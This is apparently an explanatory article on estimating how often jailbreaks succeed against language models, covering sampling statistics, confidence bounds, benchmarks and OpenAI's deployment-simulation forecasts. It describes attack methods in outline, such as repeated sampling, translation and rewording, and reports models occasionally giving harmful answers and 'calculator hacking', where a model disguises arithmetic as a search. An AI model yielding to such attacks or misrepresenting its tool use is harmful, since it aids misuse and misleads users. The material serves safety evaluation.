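# Estimating the probability of rare jailbreak successes that sampled attacks do not show

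## Why a sample of attacks misses rare successes

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse, such as working instructions for a phishing scam. Some jailbreaks put the harmful request inside a story, translate it into a less common language, or add a string of odd characters that a search algorithm found. Before a release, developers run collections of these attacks against the model and count the successes. Even a large collection is tiny compared with actual use. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) put a typical evaluation set at hundreds to thousands of queries, and the traffic of deployed models at billions a day. A failure that occurs once in a million answers will probably not appear in such a test, but users may encounter it every day.

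Estimating the probability of very rare failures is an old problem outside AI. Engineers, for example, estimate how likely a bridge is to fail in an earthquake. Many of the methods that researchers now apply to jailbreaks come from engineering and physics.

### One query, many possible answers

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. At temperature 1 the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged, and higher temperatures make them more even. At temperature 0, called greedy decoding, the software always picks the most likely token.

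When a model samples its answers at random, it can refuse the same query a thousand times and give a harmful answer the next time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows two answers that Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, gave to one request for help making a fake passport. One is a plain refusal. The other first offers general information, warns that forgery is illegal, and then starts to list the steps.

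For counting purposes, a jailbreak success is an attack attempt after which the model gives an output that a stated judge counts as harmful. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases to search for, or a second language model with written grading instructions. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the judge from the true criterion of harm, because testers care about the criterion and the judge often measures it poorly.

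The basic quantity is query risk, the probability that one sampled output to a fixed query is harmful. A query is the full input to the model, including any attack text. Jones and colleagues call query risk the elicitation probability. It depends on both the model and its settings, such as temperature.

Most jailbreak studies report a different figure, the attack success rate (ASR). This is usually the share of harmful requests on which an attack succeeded, but a study may have allowed one attempt per request or several hundred. ASR@N is the expected share of requests on which at least one of N attempts succeeds. Omitting N can badly mislead readers. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison on Llama 2 13B in which Generation Exploitation scored 89% and Greedy Coordinate Gradient scored 31%, although Generation Exploitation had 392 outputs per request to pick from and Greedy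 Coordinate Gradient had only one.

### The error of direct sampling

Direct sampling estimates the risk of a query by sending it n times and dividing the number of harmful outputs by n. Statisticians call this naive or standard Monte Carlo. Beck and Zuev (2015) give the usual analysis of its error in *Rare Event Simulation*.

Let p be the query risk. Score each output 1 if the judge counts it as harmful and 0 otherwise. The score has mean p. Since 0 and 1 are their own squares, the mean of the squared score is also p, and the variance is p − p², or p(1 − p). The estimate is the average of n such scores. Its mean is p, so direct sampling is right on average. For independent draws the variance of the average is the single-draw variance divided by n, which gives a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). An error of 0.001 is trivial when p is 0.5 and hopeless when p is 0.000001, so the useful measure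 is the standard error as a fraction of p:

relative standard error = √((1 − p)/(np))

For small p, the relative error of the estimate is about 1/√(np), where p is the probability that an output is a successful jailbreak and n is the number of outputs sampled. Since np is the expected number of successes, a relative error of 10% requires about 100 successes. That means sampling about 10,000 outputs at p = 0.01 and 100 million at p = 0.000001, for a single query, with a judge reading every output. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, suggest about a million samples for a probability near 0.00001. This is a looser standard, since it would produce about ten successes and a relative error of roughly 30%.

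Smaller samples give an estimate that is either zero or far too high. If a query has a risk of one in a million and the tester draws 10,000 outputs, there is a 99% chance of seeing no successes and estimating the risk as zero. In the remaining 1% of cases, the tester sees at least one success, and the estimate is at least one in 10,000, a hundred times too high. After zero successes, the standard error computed from the estimate is also zero, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. The tester needs an exact binomial bound instead.

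Beck and Zuev stress a major strength of direct sampling, which is that its accuracy depends only on the number of samples n and the probability p of a harmful output. The formula holds however much the harmful outputs vary in topic and phrasing, as long as the draws are independent. Faster methods lose some of this robustness, so researchers check them against direct sampling wherever they have enough compute.

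### The chance of at least one failure

Repetition works for an attacker and against a developer. Suppose users send n queries that each carry risk p, or send one such query n times. A single output is harmless with probability 1 − p. If the outputs are independent, all n of them are harmless with probability (1 − p)^n, so the probability of at least one harmful output is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that if each attempt has a 1% chance of success (p = 0.01), 90 attempts produce at least one success about 60% of the time. At the 392 attempts used in Generation Exploitation, the figure is 98%. An attacker who can make many attempts therefore does not need a reliable jailbreak. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) treat the number of outputs sampled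 as part of the attack, to be weighed against the effort of finding a better prompt.

If each output has a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the probability of at least one failure is 1% in 10,000 outputs, 63% in a million, and 95% in three million. For n outputs with failure probability p, this probability is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The expected number of failures is np, which is exactly 1 for the million outputs in this example. Angell and colleagues treat the two as roughly equal in a footnote, but that approximation holds only while np is well below 1.

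Deployment volumes are far larger. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports more than 1 billion ChatGPT users, and the United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* reports that by mid-2025 people were sending it more than 2.5 billion messages a day. Liu and colleagues point out that at that volume, a behaviour with a probability of one in a million would recur thousands of times a day. This assumes that every message carries the risk, but most messages ask for nothing harmful. If one message in a thousand carried it, the expected count would be two or three a day.

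Real queries also differ in risk. With risks p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the probability of at least one failure becomes

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Jones and colleagues call this the aggregate risk. ASR@N depends on the spread of the risks as well as their average. If 20 of 100 harmful requests always succeed and the other 80 never do, the success rate is 20% whether each request is tried once or 49 times. If all 100 requests instead have a risk of 20%, one attempt on each still gives a success rate of 20%, but 49 attempts on each break practically every request. Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this effect in Llama 2. They drew 49 outputs for each of 100 harmful requests under each of 49 decoding settings. The one-attempt success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature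 because many requests had moved from almost no risk to a small one.

This assumes that attempts are independent, which is reasonable for a user who resends the same text in a fresh conversation, but not for an attacker who uses each refusal to rewrite the request, because p then changes from one attempt to the next.

### Ten thousand answers to each request

Angell and colleagues measured how much harmful behavior a single answer per request can miss. They sent 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark for jailbreak research, to five open models trained to refuse such requests. The requests were sent as written, without any jailbreak text. Each model gave one greedy answer per request and then 10,000 sampled answers at temperature 1. The benchmark's own fine-tuned model graded each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and answers graded 0.75 or higher counted as harmful.

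| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Olmo-3-7B, 0.3% is one request out of 313. A tester who relied on greedy answers would have called the model almost perfectly safe on this benchmark and missed about 55 requests that it sometimes answers. The two columns differ in both the decoding rule and the number of answers, so part of the gap could come from using sampling instead of greedy decoding. But the share of requests with a harmful answer kept rising as Angell and colleagues drew more samples at the same temperature, which the decoding rule cannot explain.

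The ranking of the models also changed with the number of samples, so a ranking from a small test may not hold for a large deployment. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tie on greedy answers. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer because it gave harmful answers to fewer requests. After 1,000 samples per request, it gave them to more requests than Qwen2.5-7B, and by 10,000 the gap was ten percentage points. By the at-least-one formula, a request will almost surely show a success within N samples if its risk is well above 1/N, and almost surely will not if its risk is well below 1/N. A test with N samples per request therefore roughly counts the requests with a risk above 1/N. Qwen2.5-7B had more requests with fairly high risk, while Llama-3.1-8B had more with a risk between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000.

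Even 10,000 tries can miss rare successes. Olmo-3-7B gave no harmful answer to more than 80% of the requests in 10,000 tries each. For any one of those requests, the chance of a harmful answer could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 per try, at 95% confidence.

The judge is the weak point of the experiment, because repeated sampling accumulates its mistakes along with the model's failures. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, then with 10,000 samples per request it would produce at least one false success on 63% of requests. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges err, and these errors may partly explain the high figures in the table.

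Nguyen and colleagues ran a smaller test on Llama 2-7B, an older model. They sent it 50 harmful requests, again unaltered, and drew 100 answers to each at temperature 0.8, the default in the popular software Ollama. When they had drawn only one answer per request, there were no successes under any of the three judges they used. With 100 answers, the share of requests with at least one success was 100% under a judge that only checked for the absence of refusal phrases, 80% under a fine-tuned classifier, and 50% under a language model grading for specific and convincing help. Some of the apparent successes were incoherent text that contained no refusal. One author's informal reading put the share at about 42%, still far above the zero found with single answers.

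Greedy decoding (temperature 0) in deployment would reduce this variation, and *The Instability of Safety* (2025) recommends it for safety-critical uses. The paper also found that testing one answer per prompt misclassifies 7.6% of prompts. Users' wording would still vary at temperature 0, though. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase the StrongREJECT requests and found that harmless-looking rewording could change the risk by several orders of magnitude.

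### Bounding, estimating and extrapolating

When a test shows few successes or none, a tester can try to bound the success rate, estimate it, or extrapolate from it. Bounding a rate means computing a ceiling that the true rate is unlikely to exceed. This is possible even after zero successes and requires little more than independent draws, but the ceiling cannot fall much below 3 divided by the number of draws. Estimating a rate means producing a number close to the true value. That requires some successes, so the efficient methods make harmful outputs more common and then correct for the increase. Angell and colleagues sampled from a less safe version of the model and matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer outputs. Extrapolating means predicting what will happen at a scale that nobody has tested. In an example from Jones and colleagues, a developer has seen 100 jailbreaks fail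 and wants to know whether any of 100,000 more from the same source will work. The answer depends on how risk is distributed among queries more dangerous than any in the sample, and a forecaster has to make an assumption about the shape of that distribution.

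## Choosing the event and the attack distribution

A tester who reports a jailbreak probability of one in 10,000 has to say what that probability refers to. It could refer to repeated answers to a single query, one answer to each of many queries, or everything a model writes in a month. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a success rate has a definite meaning only once the tester has stated what counts as a harmful output, which distribution the harmful requests come from, and under what conditions the attacker works. Without those details, comparing two rates can be like comparing three-year survival on an old treatment with two-year survival on a new one. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) define the problem as estimating the probability that a model's output has a given property, over a formally specified distribution of inputs,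 when the property is too rare for random sampling to measure.

### Four quantities

The only randomness in query risk, written p(x) for a query x, comes from decoding, so it needs no attack distribution.

The other quantities do need one. An attack distribution is the specified random process that produces the queries. The average risk over that distribution, μ, is the probability that one output to one randomly drawn query is harmful:

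μ = E[p(x)]

Here E means the average over queries drawn from the distribution.

Success within N attempts describes an attacker who has one request and keeps trying. If the attacker resends the same query, the at-least-one formula applies, with p(x) as the risk of each attempt. If the attack rewords the request at random each time, p(x) becomes the average risk over the rewordings of that request. Averaging over requests gives ASR@N:

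ASR@N = E[1 − (1 − p(x))^N]

The fourth quantity is the probability of at least one success in a deployment of n queries, with one output per query. If the queries are drawn independently from the attack distribution, each query and its output form a trial that succeeds with probability μ, so the probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − μ)^n.

These can differ enormously for the same model. For example, 99% of queries might have a risk of 0.0000001 and the other 1% a risk of 0.01.

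| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Query risk | Depends on the query | 0.0000001 or 0.01 |
| Average risk | 0.99 × 0.0000001 + 0.01 × 0.01 | About 0.0001 |
| Success within 1,000 attempts on one random query | 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.99996 | About 1% |
| At least one success in 10,000 queries, one output each | 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 | About 63% |

In this example, a thousand attempts on one random query succeed about 1% of the time, because 1% of queries are dangerous and the attempts almost always break a dangerous query and almost never break a safe one. Treating every query as if it had the average risk, which none of them has, gives 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1,000, or 9.5%, which is more than nine times too high. The gap widens with more attempts. With 10,000 outputs to one random query, the true rate is about 1.1%, but the same calculation gives 63%, which is the chance of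 at least one success when sampling one output for each of 10,000 random queries.

Putting the average risk into the formula overstates the probability of success within N attempts, unless all queries have the same risk. This is because (1 − p)^N is convex in p, so by Jensen's inequality its average over queries is at least as large as its value at the average risk. For a deployment of fresh, independent queries, however, the formula is exact when p is the average risk.

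The probability of success within N attempts is the relevant quantity for a determined person with one harmful goal. A developer who wants to know the chance of at least one failure in the traffic needs the deployment probability, and one who wants to know the expected number of failures needs n times μ.

### Where an attack distribution comes from

Most testers start with a public benchmark, a fixed list of harmful requests. Anyone can rerun it, which makes it useful for comparing models. But the list is short and reflects its makers' choices. JailbreakBench, for example, has about 200 behaviours. Even if those were a random sample of real attackers' goals, a type of request that made up one in a thousand attacks would have an 82% chance of being absent.

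Benchmarks can also contain requests that are not harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues inspected 160 prompts that Chu and colleagues had written for a large comparison of jailbreaks. Each was supposed to violate a provider's usage policy, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged one to be a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. Models answered between 31% and 52% of the full set without any jailbreak, which a reader could easily mistake for poor safety.

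Contamination may instead make the estimated jailbreak probability too low. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI bodies, warns in its guide *Best Practice* (2026) that models trained on a benchmark's contents may score higher on it than on unseen questions. The guide concerns capability tests and excludes safeguard testing, but a model that has learned to refuse a public list of requests could look safer than it is for much the same reason.

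Applying a benchmark result beyond the listed items requires a separate statistical estimate. *New Report*, a summary of work by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates for the wider population have a larger margin of error because the benchmark's makers could have picked other questions. NIST found pairs of models that may differ significantly on the fixed benchmark but not on the wider population.

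An attack generator can produce far more queries than a benchmark contains. Jones and colleagues took a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had trained to be helpful without the usual refusals, and asked it to write queries that would get a model to explain how to make a named dangerous substance. They covered ten chemicals and nine biological substances, and sampled 100,000 queries independently at temperature 1. Because the distribution is explicit, a tester can draw from it again, split the draws into a small test and a large mock deployment, and check whether a forecast from the test matches the results in the mock deployment.

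The resulting probability still applies only to that generator. Human attackers may use tricks that the generator rarely or never writes, and Jones and colleagues restrict their misuse forecasts to attackers who do not adapt. They also assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and note that data from a beta test can reduce the mismatch but cannot account for changes over time. A generator's output need not resemble human writing. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) turn random numbers into strings of tokens and present the resulting probabilities as reference measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how often a behaviour occurs in deployment.

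The attack distribution also includes an attack's adjustable settings, such as the prompt template, the number of conversation rounds or the number of examples shown to the model. According to *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026), success rates vary substantially across these settings, yet many studies report only a few of them. The paper proposes also reporting the gap between the best reported rate and the average across settings, and the share of requests that at least one setting breaks. That share is the success rate of an attacker who tries every setting, while the average is the rate for one who picks settings at random.

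Past traffic is the only one of these sources that records what people actually ask. It includes ordinary users and whatever attackers were present, in their real proportions, but those proportions are lost if the tester keeps only the interesting cases. It also misses future users and uses that a more capable model will make possible. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts test, for example, consists of real user prompts that had previously led a model to misbehave. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 21% of the harassment prompts in that test, but only 63 of every 100,000 of its replies in production contained disallowed harassment. The extremism prompts erred in the opposite direction, producing no unsafe answers from GPT-5.4 or its three predecessors, although extremist content appeared in up to about five of every 100,000 replies in production.

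A mixture combines attack queries with ordinary ones in a stated proportion. If s is the malicious share, a the average risk of the attack queries and b the average risk of the rest, then

μ = s × a + (1 − s) × b

If one query in a thousand is malicious and the average attack risk is 10%, attacks contribute 0.0001 to the total risk. The malicious share is often a guess, and if it is ten times too low, so is the attacks' contribution. Some studies also drop the term for ordinary queries. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), for example, multiplies a measured attack rate by an adjustable adversarial share. Dropping the term is safe only if ordinary queries almost never produce harmful outputs. In this example, an ordinary-query risk of 0.0001 would double the total.

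### Deployment Simulation

OpenAI has tested how well past traffic predicts a new model's behaviour. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) draw user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations. They cut each conversation off after the chosen message and have the unreleased model write the next reply. A second model grades each reply for 20 undesired behaviours, and the share of replies with a given behaviour is the forecast of its rate after release. After release, the same grader labels a sample of the new model's real replies, so the researchers can check the forecast.

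The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026, with identifying information removed. Roughly 700,000 came from GPT-5.4. The study included only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with file attachments and traffic through the API, the interface programmers use. An attacker who automates thousands of attempts might well use the API, so this sample could underrepresent attacks.

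OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5-fold. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times bigger. These are some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Forecast | Observed | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
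| Disallowed sexual content | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

Calculator hacking means using a web browsing tool to do arithmetic while presenting it as a search. Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between the test environment and the live product. They separated the effect of these differences from changes in what users asked by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations through the test environment. They estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold with a perfect copy of the live environment.

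Assuming that each behaviour would stay as common as it had been with GPT-5.2 was about as accurate overall as Deployment Simulation, which was more accurate on only 11 of the 20 behaviours. The simulation was more useful for the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and was the more accurate method on 8 of them. Researchers outside OpenAI can use a weaker version based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. With 100,000 of these conversations, the average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold with recent private data.

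The method cannot yet measure very rare events, and OpenAI puts the limit in these experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of a million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of including. They suggest that future versions could oversample the conversations most likely to go wrong and then correct for the bias, which is the idea behind importance sampling. This would not help with failures that arise only from new capabilities that were not used in old conversations, so they still recommend separate tests for rare risks.

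Deployment Simulation measures undesired behaviour in ordinary traffic, not attack success. Many of the behaviours, such as fabricating facts, involve no attacker. Even for harmful content, the rates are shares of all replies, so calculating an attack success rate would also require a count of the attempts. A rate of 15.9 in 100,000 for help with violent wrongdoing could mean that one message in a thousand sought such help and 16% of those messages succeeded, or that one in ten did and 0.16% succeeded.

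### What to write down before sampling

Choices made after seeing the results can change the answer, even by accident. Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts and scoring rules publicly before looking at GPT-5.4's production data. They later found they had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7, a mistake that favoured their method. The public record let them correct it openly and show how the comparison changed.

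Once a tester has chosen one of the four quantities and its N or n, these items need to be in writing:

- The model version, including the date and the system prompt, which is the developer's standing set of instructions to the model. In OpenAI's data, the rate of a typical behaviour varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next, and changes to the system prompt may be part of the reason.
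- The decoding settings, including temperature, any restriction on which tokens the software may draw, and the maximum length of an answer.
- The safeguards in place, such as filters on inputs and outputs or limits on repeated requests. A bare model and the product built around it can have very different risks.
- The attack distribution: where the requests come from, how the tester selects them, which attack settings apply and what share of queries is malicious. If attackers may change method after a refusal, that needs stating too.
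- The judge, with its exact instructions. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate requests into less common languages such as Zulu and Hmong. The average success rate was 96.0% when the judge looked only for refusal phrases and 2.7% when a language model graded the content. In one set of 50 responses, 31 had merely translated the request back into English.
- The threshold at which a graded answer counts as harmful. The StrongREJECT instructions rate an answer from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is, then rescale the total to run from 0 to 1. Ratings of 3 and 4 give 0.625. That is a success under the cut-off of 0.5 that Nguyen and colleagues used, but would be a failure at 0.75.
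- The unit of independence, meaning the thing that the tester draws afresh each time.

The precision of an estimate depends on how many independent observations the sample contains. In the earlier example, sampling one output for each of a million independently drawn queries would produce about 100 successes, with a relative standard error of about 10%. Sampling ten thousand outputs for each of 100 queries would also produce about 100 successes on average, but nearly all of them would come from the dangerous queries, and a sample of 100 queries usually contains none, one or two of those. The relative standard error is then about 100%, and 37% of such tests would include no dangerous query. For a claim about the whole attack distribution, this test has 100 independent observations rather than a million, and it may have only five if the 100 queries are rewordings of five requests.

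## What a test with few or no successes shows

Suppose a tester has settled all of these choices, made 10,000 independent attempts and seen no successes. The result rules out high success probabilities, and a short calculation gives the upper bound.

### The exact binomial bound

Let p be the true success probability. The chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. If p were 0.001, a run of 10,000 failures would happen about once in 22,000 tests, so the tester can safely reject that value. If p were 0.0001, it would happen 37% of the time, so the tester cannot. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value at which the chance is exactly 5%:

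(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. The bound is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The bound is the zero-success case of a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934.

| Attempts without a success | Exact 95% bound | 3/n | Successes per million attempts at the bound |
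|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0295 | 0.03 | 29,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.00299 | 0.003 | 2,990 |
| 10,000 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 300 |
| 100,000 | 0.00003 | 0.00003 | 30 |
| 1 million | 0.000003 | 0.000003 | 3 |
| 10 million | 0.0000003 | 0.0000003 | 0.3 |

The 95% describes the procedure, which will produce a bound below the true probability p in at most 5% of tests. It does not mean that p has a 95% chance of being below 0.0003 in this test.

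A 95% upper bound of one in a million requires about 3 million attempts with no successes. A 99% bound is 4.6/n for n attempts, so it requires only about 1.5 times as many. The model's true success probability also has to be well below the bound for the test to be likely to finish without a success. If it were one in two million, a test of 3 million attempts would finish without a success only 22% of the time. Even at one in ten million, about a quarter of such tests would have at least one success.

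After k successes in n attempts, the upper bound is the value of p at which k or fewer successes would have a 5% chance. One success raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n. A two-sided interval allows a 2.5% error at each end. For 10 successes in 10,000 attempts, it runs from about 0.00048 to 0.0018. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-sided form even after zero successes, which gives an upper bound of 3.7/n at 95% rather than 3/n. Two papers can therefore report different "95%" bounds from the same test with no successes.

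A tester who computes many bounds should also expect some of them to be wrong. In the experiment by Angell and colleagues, for example, the bound of 3 in 10,000 for Olmo-3-7B applies to each clean request separately. To be 95% confident that the bounds for all 313 requests hold at once, the tester can divide the 5% error rate by 313, which raises the zero-success bound to about 9 in 10,000.

### How much a prior supplies

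A Bayesian bound does give a probability that p is below some value, but it requires a prior, a distribution describing what the tester believed about p before the test. A uniform prior treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n attempts with no successes, its 95% bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/(n+1)), nearly equal to the exact binomial bound. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, puts more weight near 0 and 1, and its 95% bound is about 1.9/n.

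Some testers might also believe that the model cannot fail at all. Let z be the prior probability that p is exactly zero, and spread the rest uniformly. A clean test is certain if p is zero, and otherwise has an average chance of 1/(n + 1). By Bayes' rule, the probability that p is zero after a clean test is

z / (z + (1 − z)/(n + 1))

These are the results of four priors after the same 10,000 clean attempts:

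| Prior | 95% upper bound | Chance of no success in the next million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.0003 | 1% |
| Jeffreys | 0.00019 | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000 chance of exactly zero, otherwise uniform | 0.00006 | 91% |
| Even chance of exactly zero, otherwise uniform | 0 | 99.99% |

The uniform and Jeffreys priors give similar upper bounds on the success rate, but their forecasts for the next million attempts differ by a factor of ten. A tester who starts by assigning a 50% chance that the true success rate is exactly zero needs only 18 attempts without a success to get a 95% upper bound of zero.

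The prior matters this much because 10,000 attempts barely distinguish between very small probabilities. The chance of seeing no successes is 99% if p is one in a million and 99.99% if p is one in a hundred million, so any strong preference for the smaller value has to come from the prior.

A prior that gives some probability to a success rate of exactly zero is hard to justify for a model sampled at temperature 1, because such a model gives every token, and therefore every harmful text, some chance of appearing. Nazeri and colleagues note that the success probability is rarely exactly zero. A prior based on risks measured in earlier models would be easier to defend, provided the new model resembles them.

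### Repeated attempts on the same requests

If the 10,000 attempts consist of 50 attempts on each of 200 requests, they provide less information about the whole attack distribution than one attempt on each of 10,000 different requests would.

Let m be the number of attempts per request and ρ the correlation between the scores of two attempts on the same request. The variance of the estimated success rate is then larger than for independent attempts by a factor that survey statisticians call the design effect:

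design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With m = 50 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 5.9. Dividing 10,000 by 5.9 gives an effective sample of about 1,700 and an upper bound of about 0.0018, six times the earlier bound. This is approximate because the design effect corrects the variance, not the chance of a test with no successes. If some requests had a 10% chance of success and the rest had none, ρ would also be about 0.1, and an exact calculation would give a bound of about 0.0015.

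A test without successes cannot estimate ρ. The correlation depends on how much risk varies between requests, but in a clean test every score is zero, so there is no variation to measure and the usual formula gives zero divided by zero. Two models can have the same average risk of 0.0005 but very different values of ρ. If every request to a model carries that risk, ρ is zero and only 0.7% of such tests would be clean. If one request in 2,000 always succeeds and the others never do, ρ is 1 and 90% would be clean, because a sample of 200 requests would usually include none that succeed.

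The tester therefore has to take ρ from elsewhere, perhaps from an older model that failed often enough to measure it. It is safer to count each request as one observation, which is a success if any of its 50 attempts succeeds. Zero successes in 200 requests then gives a bound of 0.015, which is weak but needs no assumption about ρ. This bound also holds for the average risk of a single attempt, because 50 attempts are at least as likely to produce a success as one. Using the same 10,000 attempts on 10,000 independently drawn requests would bring the bound back to 0.0003.

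### Stopping early

The Clopper-Pearson bound assumes that the tester chose n in advance. Suppose the tester wants to show that p is below 0.001, for which about 3,000 attempts with no successes are enough. If one success appears, the tester might continue to about 4,700 attempts, where one success would still pass, then to 6,300 for two successes or 7,800 for three. A model whose true p is 0.001 has a 5% chance of passing each check on its own, but about an 11% chance of passing at least one of the four, and it would eventually pass if the checks continued without limit.

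Checking the results early does not invalidate the 95% upper bound while there are no successes. If the true success probability is p, the bound can fall below p only after a long enough run without a success, and the chance of such a run is at most 5% however often the tester checks. The chance of error can exceed 5% if the tester continues after a success and still uses the ordinary bound, or discards a run that had successes and starts again.

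*Quantitative Certification of Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a rule of this kind, in which sampling continues until the lower bound on the rate of biased responses rises above a threshold or the upper bound falls below it. Such a rule keeps its stated confidence only if the bounds are anytime-valid, meaning that they hold at every sample size simultaneously.

To build such a bound, the tester can choose a set of alternative probabilities before the test and give each a weight. After every attempt, the tester calculates how likely the results so far would be under the weighted alternatives and divides this by how likely they would be under a candidate value p. If p is the true value, the ratio has an expected value of 1 at every step, so by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The upper bound is the highest p for which the ratio is still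 below 20.

How much higher the bound is than for a test of fixed length depends on the weights. With half the weight on exactly zero and half spread evenly between 0 and 1, the bound after n attempts without a success is about 3.7/n, or 0.00037 for 10,000 attempts. After one success in 10,000 attempts, the bound is about 0.0016, compared with 0.00047 for a test of fixed length.

### The argument from software reliability

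Engineers faced the same problem long before language models. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered software that may fail no more than once in 10 million to once in a billion missions. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that similar requirements of less than one failure in a billion hours prompted their work on the subject. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that software fails less than once in a billion hours would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

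Butler and Finelli conclude that statistical testing cannot establish such reliability. They also reject two ways around the problem. The first is to use reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the falling failure rate as programmers fix faults, but these still require excessive testing at these levels. The second is to have separate teams write several versions of a program, so that one can still work when another fails. If two versions each failed once in 100,000 runs, independently of each other, both would fail on the same run once in 10 billion. But verifying independence at that level would take as much testing as verifying the reliability itself.

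A developer who multiplies a model's failure rate by the miss rate of a separate output filter assumes that the two fail independently. If each rate is one in 1,000, the product is one in a million, but an attack that makes the model answer in code might defeat both at once.

The central distinction in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) is between achieving very high reliability and demonstrating it. A program may be that reliable even though nobody can show it. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that engineers can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest".

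Language models are much faster to test than flight software. Attempts take seconds and run in parallel, so running 3 million of them is a large but possible experiment, while testing flight software for 3 billion hours is not possible. For a single attack distribution, and with a judge that makes almost no mistakes, it may therefore be possible to show that the success rate is below one in a million. Showing that it is below one in a billion would still take 3 billion attempts with no successes.

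Another reply is that engineers also have evidence from how they designed and built the system. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* discusses IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, which recommends probabilistic testing but recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult. In a Bayesian analysis, evidence about design enters through the prior. It can legitimately lower the bound, but someone then has to justify numbers in the prior that the test cannot check.

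The most promising reply is that the argument applies only to tests that run the system unchanged and count failures. A tester who can change a language model and read its token probabilities can use importance sampling instead. This can require far less testing when the tester has a good idea of how the model fails, but no fully general method avoids the need for extensive testing.

### Certificates for language models

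Since 2024, researchers have used binomial bounds to "certify" language models. The certificate is usually a Clopper-Pearson interval for the probability of some behaviour over a specified distribution of prompts.

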